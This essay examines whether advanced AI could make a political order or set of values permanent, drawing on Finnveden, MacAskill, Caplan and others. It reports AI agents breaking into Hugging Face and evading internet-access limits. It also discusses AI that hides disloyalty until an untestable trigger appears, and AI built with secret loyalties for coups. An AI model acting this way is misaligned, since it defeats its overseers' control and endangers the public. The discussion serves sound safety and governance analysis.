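Scientists are a long way from being able to emulate a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also not enough. Biologists have had one since 1986 for a roundworm with 302 neurons, but they still can't reproduce all the worm's behaviour on a computer. Emulation is probably decades away unless AI greatly speeds up the research. AI that could do that might transform the economy before anyone emulated a person.

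### Building with atoms

Molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing, would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. The eventual goal is a machine that can make almost any stable structure, including computer chips, medicines and copies of itself. Living cells do something similar when they use DNA to assemble proteins, so at least some forms of molecular manufacturing are possible.

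The copying matters because atoms are small. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 of them. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to build a one-kilogram object. Useful production would therefore require an enormous number of machines, and the practical way to get them would be to have machines build more machines.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses fruit flies to show how fast complex things can multiply. In ideal conditions, the total mass of a fruit fly population can double in less than a week. A kilogram of machines that doubled every week would become a million tonnes in 30 weeks, if energy and raw materials lasted. Large automated factories would multiply more slowly. If each could build another like it in two years, and owners used three quarters of them to build more factories, the number would double about every two and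 a half years.

Cheap local production of almost anything would disrupt trade, since a country would need designs and raw materials more than finished imports. It could also disrupt the balance of power, because a state could build weapons quickly and perhaps in secret. It could therefore create one of Bostrom's vulnerabilities as well as great wealth.

Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. Researchers have moved single atoms since the 1980s, and biologists can now design new proteins, but neither technique is close to being able to make ordinary goods. As with emulation, building such a machine within the next few decades would probably require a lot of help from AI.

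### Settlements that can do without Earth

Space stations and bases depend on supplies from Earth. A self-sustaining settlement would have to make its own air, food, medicines, machinery and replacement parts. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves for two years into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the operators had to pump in more. Biosphere 2 also had outside electricity and help nearby, which a self-sustaining settlement in space would lack.

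The cost of putting a kilogram of cargo into orbit has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $3,000 on today's reusable rockets. But a space settlement would also need thousands of industries, which cheaper launches don't provide. Ćirković, who thinks space settlement would protect humanity against almost every catastrophe, accepts that it won't happen soon.

An independent settlement on Mars would be a new political power that governments on Earth might struggle to control, because a radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive and the journey takes months. Its early effects on the present order would be small, since a few thousand settlers would hardly affect how eight billion other people live. Settlement could eventually reinforce itself if each colony founded more colonies.

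### Catastrophe

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much a catastrophe will change the world order. The Black Death, for example, improved the position of peasants in some parts of Europe and worsened it in others.

In both western and eastern Europe, the plague left too few people to work the land. The English government tried to hold wages at their old level by law. But a landlord with empty fields could gain by hiring his neighbour's runaway serfs, and enough landlords did so to undermine the law. Labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century, and serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500.

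In Prussia, Poland and other lands east of the river Elbe, landlords eventually imposed harsher serfdom. They cooperated more effectively, and the weaker towns gave runaways less refuge. Rulers who needed the nobles' support passed laws that tied peasants to the land. Serfdom lasted in Prussia until 1807 and in Russia until 1861.

The plague was only one cause of this divergence. It may have been milder in parts of Poland, and the eastern laws mostly came a century or more later, when western Europe's demand for grain gave landlords another reason to want unpaid labour. Still, a labour shortage can either raise workers' wages or give employers a reason to take away workers' freedom, and the outcome depended largely on who was already able to organise.

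A severe pandemic today would also leave most buildings and machines intact, but the workforce is more specialised than it was in medieval times. If the pandemic killed 30% of people at random, only about 17% of five-person teams (0.7^5) would keep all their members. Some teams would lose skills that nobody else nearby had. Employers might automate the dead workers' jobs, which medieval landlords couldn't do, so survivors might not gain the bargaining power that English labourers did.

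A nuclear war would destroy cities, factories and governments, especially those of the great powers. Countries that had stayed out of it might then lead the world, if their own economies survived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, but some climate researchers expect that smoke from burning cities would cause famine worldwide.

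Survivors might create a world authority to control the remaining weapons, or they might rearm because they trusted one another even less. The aftermath of the Second World War gives some reason to expect rearmament. Most scientists on the American bomb project favoured international control of atomic energy, but governments failed to agree on it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

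The table rates each shock on the assumption that it happens. The dates assume that AI does not greatly speed up research.

| Shock | Reach | Feedback | Outruns institutions | Hard to undo | How far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap mass destruction | Wide | Attacks inspire imitators | Yes | Yes | Unknown, perhaps never |
| Solar power and storage | Mainly production | Strong | No | Yes | Under way, with decades to go |
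| Greatly extended lives | Wide | Weak | No | Yes | No reliable estimate |
| Whole-brain emulation | Wide | Strong | Yes | Probably | Probably decades |
| Molecular manufacturing | Wide | Strong if machines copy themselves | Yes | Probably | Probably decades |
| Self-sustaining space settlement | Small at first | Slow | No | Yes, once independent | Probably many decades |
| Nuclear war | Wide | Possible, through rearmament | Yes | Depends on surviving industry | Possible at any time |
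| Severe pandemic | Wide | Uncertain | Yes | Depends on who can organise afterwards | Possible at any time |

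## Whether technology could make a configuration permanent

A war, a pandemic or a new kind of machine might end the present order and leave behind one that lasts no longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make something far more durable possible. Their argument has four premises:

- People could store a detailed set of values indefinitely without losing any information.
- They could build AI systems that competently pursued those values.
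- They could stop the institution's values from drifting, even if individual AI systems sometimes changed.
- An institution with uncontested military and economic power could survive disasters and defeat its opponents.

If all four are true, an institution run by AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal might be to keep a democracy running, or to make everyone honour a particular religion.

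This is a claim about feasibility, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues grant that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change. They do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, because AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. They also assume that most of the economic and military powers have already agreed to set up the institution, and leave aside how that agreement would be reached.

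### Keeping the record intact

For most of history people passed on their values by word of mouth, and each generation changed them a little. Writing preserved people's words but not their judgement, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of gene editing. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and consult it about each new problem. The mind might be an emulation of a founder, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

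Digital records do decay, because a stray particle or a worn part can turn a 0 into a 1. The remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and restore any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each of five copies has a 1% chance of corruption every year, whatever happens to the others. The majority fails only if at least three go wrong in the same year, and the chance of that is

10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

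or about one in 100,000. Five copies are too few for a million years, but adding more helps enormously:

| Copies | Chance that most fail in a given year | Chance that this happens within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Practically certain |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 2,300 |
| 21 | 1 in 30 quadrillion | 1 in 30 billion |

The same method works for calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common answer goes into the next step. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps doubles the hardware needed for each one.

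These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. A flood can ruin every copy in one building, so the institution would have to scatter them across the Earth and eventually across space. With that precaution, the premise about storage is very secure. But error correction also preserves any mistakes in what people stored, so if the founders described their goal badly, the institution would keep the bad description for ever.

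### Getting machines to pursue the goal

Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and got round the restrictions OpenAI had placed on their internet access. OpenAI is one of the richest AI developers and had strong reasons to prevent this. If it can't reliably make its systems respect a limit on internet access, nobody should trust a similar system to uphold a constitution.

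Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough. The institution wouldn't have to control anything much cleverer than the AI's supervisors. Because it had no rivals, it could also use methods that are too slow and expensive for a company with competitors. It could spend decades studying a single system, test it in thousands of simulated emergencies, and examine its internal calculations for signs of disloyalty. The failures of 2026 happened under commercial pressure, so they are weaker evidence about what people could achieve in a century without competitors.

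Testing could still miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives a signal the testers cannot produce. The signal might be the two prime factors of a particular number. Any computer can check them by multiplying, but if the number has enough digits, no existing computer can find them, so a system that waited for them would pass every test. To guard against this, the institution could closely supervise its AI whenever something unprecedented appeared. It could also look for the hidden plan directly, if it could read the system's internal calculations well enough. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could do so if it chose its systems partly for being easy to read.

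A bigger difficulty is that the institution has a century to spare only if it is already dominant. Until it has loyal AI, it must hold that position with human soldiers and officials, who can mutiny, retire or change their minds. If developers deploy misaligned AGI widely before then, there may be no time to solve the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would then rule the world. Those systems would face their own alignment problem whenever they built successors, and it is unclear whether their rule would be stable.

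### Old values and new facts

A perfectly stored rule can still become unclear when the world changes. Until the 1960s, doctors generally considered people dead once their heart and breathing had stopped. Then ventilators could keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead. A machine built in 1950 to protect every living person would have had to choose between the two definitions, and no record from 1950 could have settled the choice because nobody had needed to think about it.

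Learning may also change the goals themselves. If engineers could write an AI's goal as a separate formula, the AI could learn new facts without altering that formula. But human values seem to be mixed up with our habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with experience. The same might be true of AGI.

An institution could limit this value drift by giving important decisions to a fresh copy of the original AI that has learned only what it needs for the case. It could also present the facts to several copies in different orders and have them vote. Systems that have changed little could supervise those that have learned a lot. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

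Voting among copies of an AI corrects mistakes only if the copies make different ones. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the same bad argument misleads all five, the majority is wrong as often as any single copy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing a safe option in such cases and then keeping the AI away from the subject that caused the problem. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophy, or stop all technological and social change.

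Stopping all change would probably prevent most drift, since there would be few new facts to interpret. But a civilisation that stopped inventing things before it could leave the Earth would die out when the planet became uninhabitable. The premise about drift is therefore most convincing when applied to rulers who want their values to last and don't mind a stagnant world.

Careful thought might also lead Catholic, communist and liberal institutions to the same values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, if so, nobody could lock in many different sets of values through institutions that kept doing philosophy. People could still do so through institutions that refused to do philosophy. Convergence would therefore reduce the number of possible end states, but it gives no reason to think a society would keep changing after reaching one.

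### Disasters and enemies

*The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. But the estimate is for human beings. A biological virus could not infect AI systems, and large asteroids and eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. An institution with nuclear reactors or a few years of stored energy could wait for the sky to clear. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it should last for at least millions of years if nobody attacks it.

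Human enemies would find it hard to overthrow an institution whose army, power stations and government were run by loyal AI systems, because a strike or mutiny by people would achieve nothing. At the extreme, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight chips that together probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people round the clock would cost about $730 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. But computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper per decade, depending on the estimate. After a hundredfold fall, the surveillance would cost about 6% of today's world output.

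Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might let people say what they liked, because its machines would stay loyal whatever the public thought.

Hackers are a more serious threat, and Finnveden and colleagues see cybersecurity as the main uncertainty in this part of their argument. Extra copies don't protect against a flaw that every copy shares, so a world government that ran on one kind of AI could fail everywhere at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, without any attacker involved.

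A dominant institution could use several system designs so that one flaw would not disable all its systems. It would then have to check the loyalty of each design, and the systems might interpret the constitution differently. It could also use AI to search its own code for weaknesses, but enemies with enough computing power might use AI to find them too, and nobody knows which side would gain more. The institution could restrict access to computers, but its safety would then depend on never making a serious mistake in enforcing that restriction.

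Aliens could match or exceed the institution's power, but they probably won't be a concern for a long time. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity's descendants first see another civilisation billions of years from now, even under assumptions that make aliens fairly common. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will leave at most a few dozen galaxies within reach of any civilisation, so an institution that already ruled every galaxy within its reach would never meet an outsider again.

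### Rulers who do not die

MacAskill describes several other ways a configuration could last a very long time, some of which would keep people in charge. The simplest is to stop rulers from dying. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Such copies might not trust one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would care about its own happiness. The real Stalin had many of his closest associates shot, and he might also have killed a rival who thought exactly as he did. A single Stalin who did not age would avoid this problem.

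In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule was short-lived inherently or by accident. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany, and Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even while their policies starved millions of people. Caplan thinks totalitarian rule did not last longer mainly because of succession. Rush observed in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship eventually faces a succession crisis.

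The Soviet Union and China both changed under leaders who were less willing to accept that sacrifice. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, also regards Khrushchev and Deng as more reform-minded than their predecessors.

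Research on a larger number of dictators seems to give death a smaller role, but the results are consistent with Caplan's account. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact the following year, compared with 43% when a dictator left in some other way. But a ruler who dies in office has usually kept the loyalty of his supporters, whereas a coup shows that a regime was already in trouble. A regime can also survive while its policies change, as Communist rule did in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and in China after Mao's.

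Using historical data on how leaders lose power, Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer if leaders stopped ageing. Dictators in his data last about 12 years on average, and most fall to ambitious people around them before old age becomes a problem. Ageing may matter more now than it used to. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, while democratic leaders have stayed at around 55.

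An average can also hide rare cases. If one dictator in 250 ruled for an extra thousand years and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by four years. There are about 55 dictators in the world. If each rules for 12 years, a thousand-year ruler would appear about once every 55 years at that rate. We cannot learn from historical data whether such people would exist, because every dictator so far has been mortal. Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that ending ageing would not entrench most dictators, but we can infer little from it about the few who have already eliminated their rivals.

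### People designed to agree

New generations of ordinary citizens also replace old ones, and the young often reject their parents' beliefs. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. If all of a dictator's subjects were designed to love him, he would not need secret police to stay in power.

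Technology for ensuring that future leaders are loyal could matter more than surveillance. Caplan argues that better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the regimes could already control dissidents. The danger came from secret sceptics who rose to the top of the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might screen them out. But genes only shift the odds of holding a political opinion, so a genetic test would miss many sceptics and exclude many loyal members. Designing AI minds directly could be much more precise, if engineers had solved alignment.

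Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If slave owners in 1800 had been able to choose their children's opinions, many would have made them approve of slavery. With the same power, parents today might remove the disagreements that would have led their grandchildren to better ideas. But some parents would want children who thought for themselves, and a small minority of open-minded people might be enough to revive debate, unless the majority stopped them.

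Each generation could control the next by designing it, but people's views can still change during their own lives. If people could edit their own minds, they could prevent that as well. A religious believer might make himself unable to doubt, and a party member might make her loyalty permanent to prove her sincerity. Someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to reverse the edit. Most people might refuse such a drastic step, but lock-in would only require those with lasting power to accept it.

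Technological maturity would end the disruption from new inventions and also help rulers avoid blunders. As MacAskill points out, very advanced AI could forecast the results of their decisions much better. But ideas can transform a society without any great invention. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire over roughly three centuries using roads, ships and writing that already existed. Technological maturity might therefore do little to preserve values unless rulers also controlled what people could believe.

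### Nothing has lasted so far

None of this has happened, and history gives a strong reason for doubt. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's chance of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires Arbesman studied lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. At that rate, about one empire in a hundred would last 1,000 years, and practically none would last 10,000.

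Other institutions have similar records. Resilience describes a larger study of states, in which a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg report in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years.

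These figures are evidence against the idea that an order becomes safe just by lasting a long time. An order with a hazard rate of one in ten million per year would have good odds of lasting a million years, but that rate is more than 40,000 times lower than the average for Arbesman's empires.

The records also show that some features last much longer than others. Three quarters of Chinese emperors reigned for less than twenty years, but the office lasted, with interruptions, for more than two thousand. Some constitutions also seem much less likely to fail than others. If every constitution had a 50% chance of failing in any 19-year period, fewer than one in 5,000 would last as long as the American one has, and countries have adopted far fewer than 5,000. Hazard rates therefore depend on circumstances that people can sometimes change, though nobody has yet come close to reducing one by a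 factor of 40,000.

In response to this history, MacAskill compares the course of civilisation to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. Past change therefore doesn't prove that there will always be change. The comparison doesn't establish that history will settle too, since the weather is also unpredictable and never settles. A better reply is that past orders ended for particular reasons, which technology might remove. The table sets out the main reasons that Finnveden and colleagues identify.

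| Cause of instability | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government |
| Ageing and death | Khrushchev and Deng abandoned many of their predecessors' policies | Ageless people, or AI systems that hold office |
| Technologies that favour new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, or a lead too large for rivals to overcome |
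| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI in the army and police |

Foreign influence can be hard to remove without a world government. Japan almost gave up guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan describes a similar dilemma for totalitarian states. Their officials lose faith in the system if they see richer and freer countries, but a state that cuts itself off falls behind and may become easy to conquer. A world government would avoid both problems because there would be no other countries. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them might also be stable, since their officials would see only misery abroad.

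All four remedies would have to work together. A world government with human soldiers could still suffer a coup, and an ageless dictator could still lose a war. The list of causes may also be incomplete, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the familiar causes of political collapse might expose others that no earlier order survived long enough to encounter. Something similar happened with disease in rich countries, where infections were among the biggest killers in 1900. After doctors and engineers brought most of them under control, people lived decades longer on average, but then died of heart disease, cancer and other illnesses of old age.

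The comparison could be too pessimistic, because an institution could replace every one of its machines, while doctors can't replace every worn part of a body. The institution would still need to know which parts had gone wrong.

### Millions or trillions of years

Finnveden and colleagues consider their claims about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about aligning AI and keeping its goals stable. They know of no convincing argument that total stability is impossible, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

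Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so even if it stagnated completely. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and therefore further technological progress. Physicists also cannot be sure what will happen over a trillion years, which is more than seventy times the universe's current age of about 13.8 billion years. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for that long. They think their arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

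Their confidence about millions of years is reasonable if alignment is solvable and defenders can keep hackers out, but we don't yet know whether either condition holds. The case for trillions depends much more on the absence of problems that nobody has thought of. Experience would provide evidence only slowly. If an institution ran for a thousand years without failing, statisticians could conclude only that its annual risk of failure was probably below 0.3%. At a risk of 0.3%, it would last about another three centuries on average. To draw a stronger conclusion, they would need to understand why it had not failed.

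## How likely deliberate lock-in is

Even if an institution could last for millions of years, somebody would have to want one, gain enough power to build it, and hold off rivals until it was secure. Any of these steps could fail, but even a small chance of success might lead to lock-in if it persisted for long enough.

### Given enough time

Karnofsky points out that staying open is harder for a society than locking itself in. A society that has resisted lock-in for a thousand years can still come to favour it, and a few years of favouring it may be enough to make its arrangements permanent.

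Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state. The chance that it does so within *n* years is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000. In a society of digital people who lived a hundred times as fast as we do, the chance would reach 63% in ten years if the risk depended on how many decisions they made.

This conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying about the same. If it halved every century, the chance of lock-in in each century, if it had not already happened, would be roughly 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total chance would never pass about 18%, however long the society lasted. The yearly chance might fall if each failed attempt taught people how to prevent the next one. It might rise if people ran out of improvements to make, because they would then have less to lose by keeping things as they were.

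Lock-in also requires a permanent regime. If lock-in had a 0.1% chance each year, but locked-in regimes lasted about 220 years on average, like the empires Arbesman studied, the world would spend less than a fifth of its time under them. Extinction could also end a society's openness. If it too had a 0.1% chance each year, half of all open societies would die out before anyone locked them in. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows the yearly chance of lock-in, or whether it would stay high enough for long enough.

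### Buying time

Rulers may not need a permanent system at the start, because they could extend their hold on power in stages. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in his Forethought essay. In his example, the leaders of a new world government first make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Twenty such stages would keep them in power for about 10.5 million years.

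The table shows the share of regimes that would survive under three assumptions. In the last column, the yearly risk stays constant at the average for Arbesman's empires.

| Stages completed | Years in power | 10% chance of failure at every stage | Chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage | Same yearly risk as past empires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% | 24% |
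| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% | Practically none |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% | Practically none |

If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, about 81% of regimes never fall. If it stays at 10%, they all fall eventually, but one in eight lasts ten million years.

Even a constant 10% chance of failure per stage is a demanding assumption, because each stage is twice as long as the one before and the yearly risk has to halve every time. Rulers might manage this for a while, perhaps by automating the army in one stage and ending their own ageing in the next. To get through twenty stages, they would have to cut the yearly risk about 500,000-fold. Past empires did not reduce their yearly risk in this way, and at their rate the chance of failure grows from 4% in the first stage to 77% in the sixth, which lasts 320 years.

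MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a group might at first want only to stay in office and start fixing laws or values later, so a lock-in could come about without anyone having planned it. One reader replied that his example seems to hold the rulers' motives constant. If rulers also had a 5% chance of choosing to give up power at each stage, the share still in power after twenty stages would drop from 12% to 4%.

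The point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology for indefinite control. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have passed it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with amendments, for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligent AI, and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the far future by writing a document, though most people who write constitutions have no such lasting influence.

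### Why rulers would try

A ruler who expects to die in twenty years has no personal stake in what happens to the regime in two hundred. If he could live indefinitely, self-interest would give him a reason to care about its survival that far ahead. MacAskill adds that such a ruler would have AI advisers to tell him how to stay in power.

Other rulers have wanted their beliefs to outlive them. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and punished people who stayed away from Anglican services. These cases are good evidence that rulers often try to entrench an ideology, but weaker evidence that they succeed,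 because Mary's policy ended when she died after five years on the throne.

People who don't want to rule for ever may still fear that somebody worse will do so. A liberal government could worry that fascists will one day take over and make their rule permanent, and fascists could have the same worry about liberals or communists. Democracies have acted on such fears. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. West Germany's 1949 constitution therefore banned any amendment that would remove democracy or the protection of human dignity.

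Rapid change would give governments another motive. A government facing cheap biological weapons or an unusually persuasive new ideology might introduce mass surveillance for safety, and the public might support it. The same surveillance would help the government watch its opponents. Officials could sincerely regard the system as temporary and still find reasons to renew it every year.

Many leaders do give up power. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and most elected leaders leave office when they lose. Karnofsky notes that today's governments mostly aim to improve people's lives, which gives them a reason to keep changing things. MacAskill chose his historical cases because someone in them tried to entrench an ideology, so we can't use them to estimate how many rulers would try.

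But a minority of governments willing to attempt lock-in could be enough. If ten governments had the means and each had an independent 20% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be 89%. Whether the attempt succeeded would depend on how many people it needed and what the other nine governments did.

### Fewer people to persuade

Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help from people who might refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but troops did not storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

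In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for human support, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that passed every security test and later turned on the government that had bought them. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, sway the public and break into computers until they were strong enough to take over.

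The more people a conspiracy needs, the more likely it is to be exposed. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to 95%. A thousand copies of one AI system offer much less protection against such a plot than a thousand soldiers, because the copies will probably all obey or all refuse.

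The argument is convincing about what would happen once AI ran armies and ministries. It is less clear that conspirators could get AI that reliably obeyed them. While alignment remains unsolved, anybody who used AI in a coup might not end up in charge. Armed forces would also have to hand control of most of their weapons to AI first, which would give lawmakers time to object.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to. Its members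 could watch one another, which would make it harder for one person to take control. The coalition might still dominate everyone outside it, so a coalition protects better against a dictator than against lock-in.

### The competition objection

A coup in one country would leave about two hundred others outside its control. Even a government with complete control at home could lose a war, or have to change its ways to keep up with more productive neighbours. Karnofsky regards this competition between countries as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove.

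In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that immortality is not enough to produce a takeover or stable values. Immortals could compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep altering it and it tends to decay. Lock-in by takeover would require a single power to defeat everyone else and keep its own values fixed. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI improving itself so suddenly that nobody can respond, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

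In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He finds it hard to see how people could escape competition without at least one of them. A reader can make a rough estimate by giving each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that none appears is 12.5%. Getting that below 1% would require a chance of almost 80% for each. But even at 30% each, the chance that at least one appears is about 66%.

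Karnofsky and MacAskill reply to the competition objection with conditions similar to these. They suggest that one power might gain an unbeatable early lead, that the great powers might agree to divide up space, or that space settlements might be easy to defend. MacAskill adds that a country need not rule the world to lock in its own institutions, if it can keep its share of global power.

### A lead of a few months

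Karnofsky suggests that the first country or company to automate research, even if it were only a few months ahead, could soon have the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. A three-month lead would amount to 300 years only if technology advanced 1,200 times as fast as before. At the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, it would amount to two and a half years. The United States had a longer lead than that after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own.

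The lead could grow, however. Suppose two developers follow the earlier model of AI improving its own software, with a first doubling that takes six months, and one starts six months before the other. When the second developer starts, the leader's software is twice as good. What happens next depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research doubles:

| *r* | Leader's advantage two years after it starts | After four years |
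|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.9 times | 41 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 1.25 times |

A small lead can therefore become decisive, as MacAskill expects, but only if *r* is above 1. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so we don't yet know whether leads will grow or shrink.

The model also leaves out imitation. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, work out its methods or steal its software. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. In September 2026, Anthropic and Google each announced a new AI model while OpenAI was holding one back, which suggests that no American company was far ahead of the others. The gap between countries may be larger, and it would matter more if governments took control of the companies.

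### Dividing space by treaty

If the great powers saw that a race for dominance was dangerous, they might agree in advance who gets which part of the galaxy. Ordinary treaties fail when one side grows strong enough to break them. MacAskill proposes that two countries could design all their military and police AI to uphold the agreement, so that neither government could order an attack. Both would gain by avoiding war.

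Assadi says that even rational parties may fail to cooperate because each knows things the other doesn't, or because they can't commit to keeping a promise. AI enforcement would solve the commitment problem, but only if each country could verify what the other's machines were built to do and be sure that no hidden factory was making machines that would violate the agreement. MacAskill says that future advances in reading an AI's internal calculations would make such treaties possible in principle. Nobody can yet read those calculations reliably enough for a country to stake its survival on the results.

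A division of space would also have to include everyone who could get there. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands beyond Europe between them along a line in the Atlantic. England, France and the Netherlands had not signed, and they founded colonies on both sides of it. The Antarctic Treaty has worked better. It has frozen territorial claims since 1961 and allows members to inspect one another's bases. But there has been little in Antarctica worth fighting for, and there would be far more in a galaxy of over a hundred billion stars.

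### Cheap defence

Defence dominance, in which territory is much easier to hold than to seize, has so far been temporary on Earth. Castles protected their owners until cannon could break the walls, and trenches held up armies in the First World War until commanders found ways through them. MacAskill therefore has to explain why a future defensive advantage might last.

His main reason is space settlement. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so an invader would have to carry or build everything it needed, while the defenders could draw on the whole output of their own star. If that made star systems nearly impossible to capture, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Allocating them by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

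The allocation could happen soon after an explosion in technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

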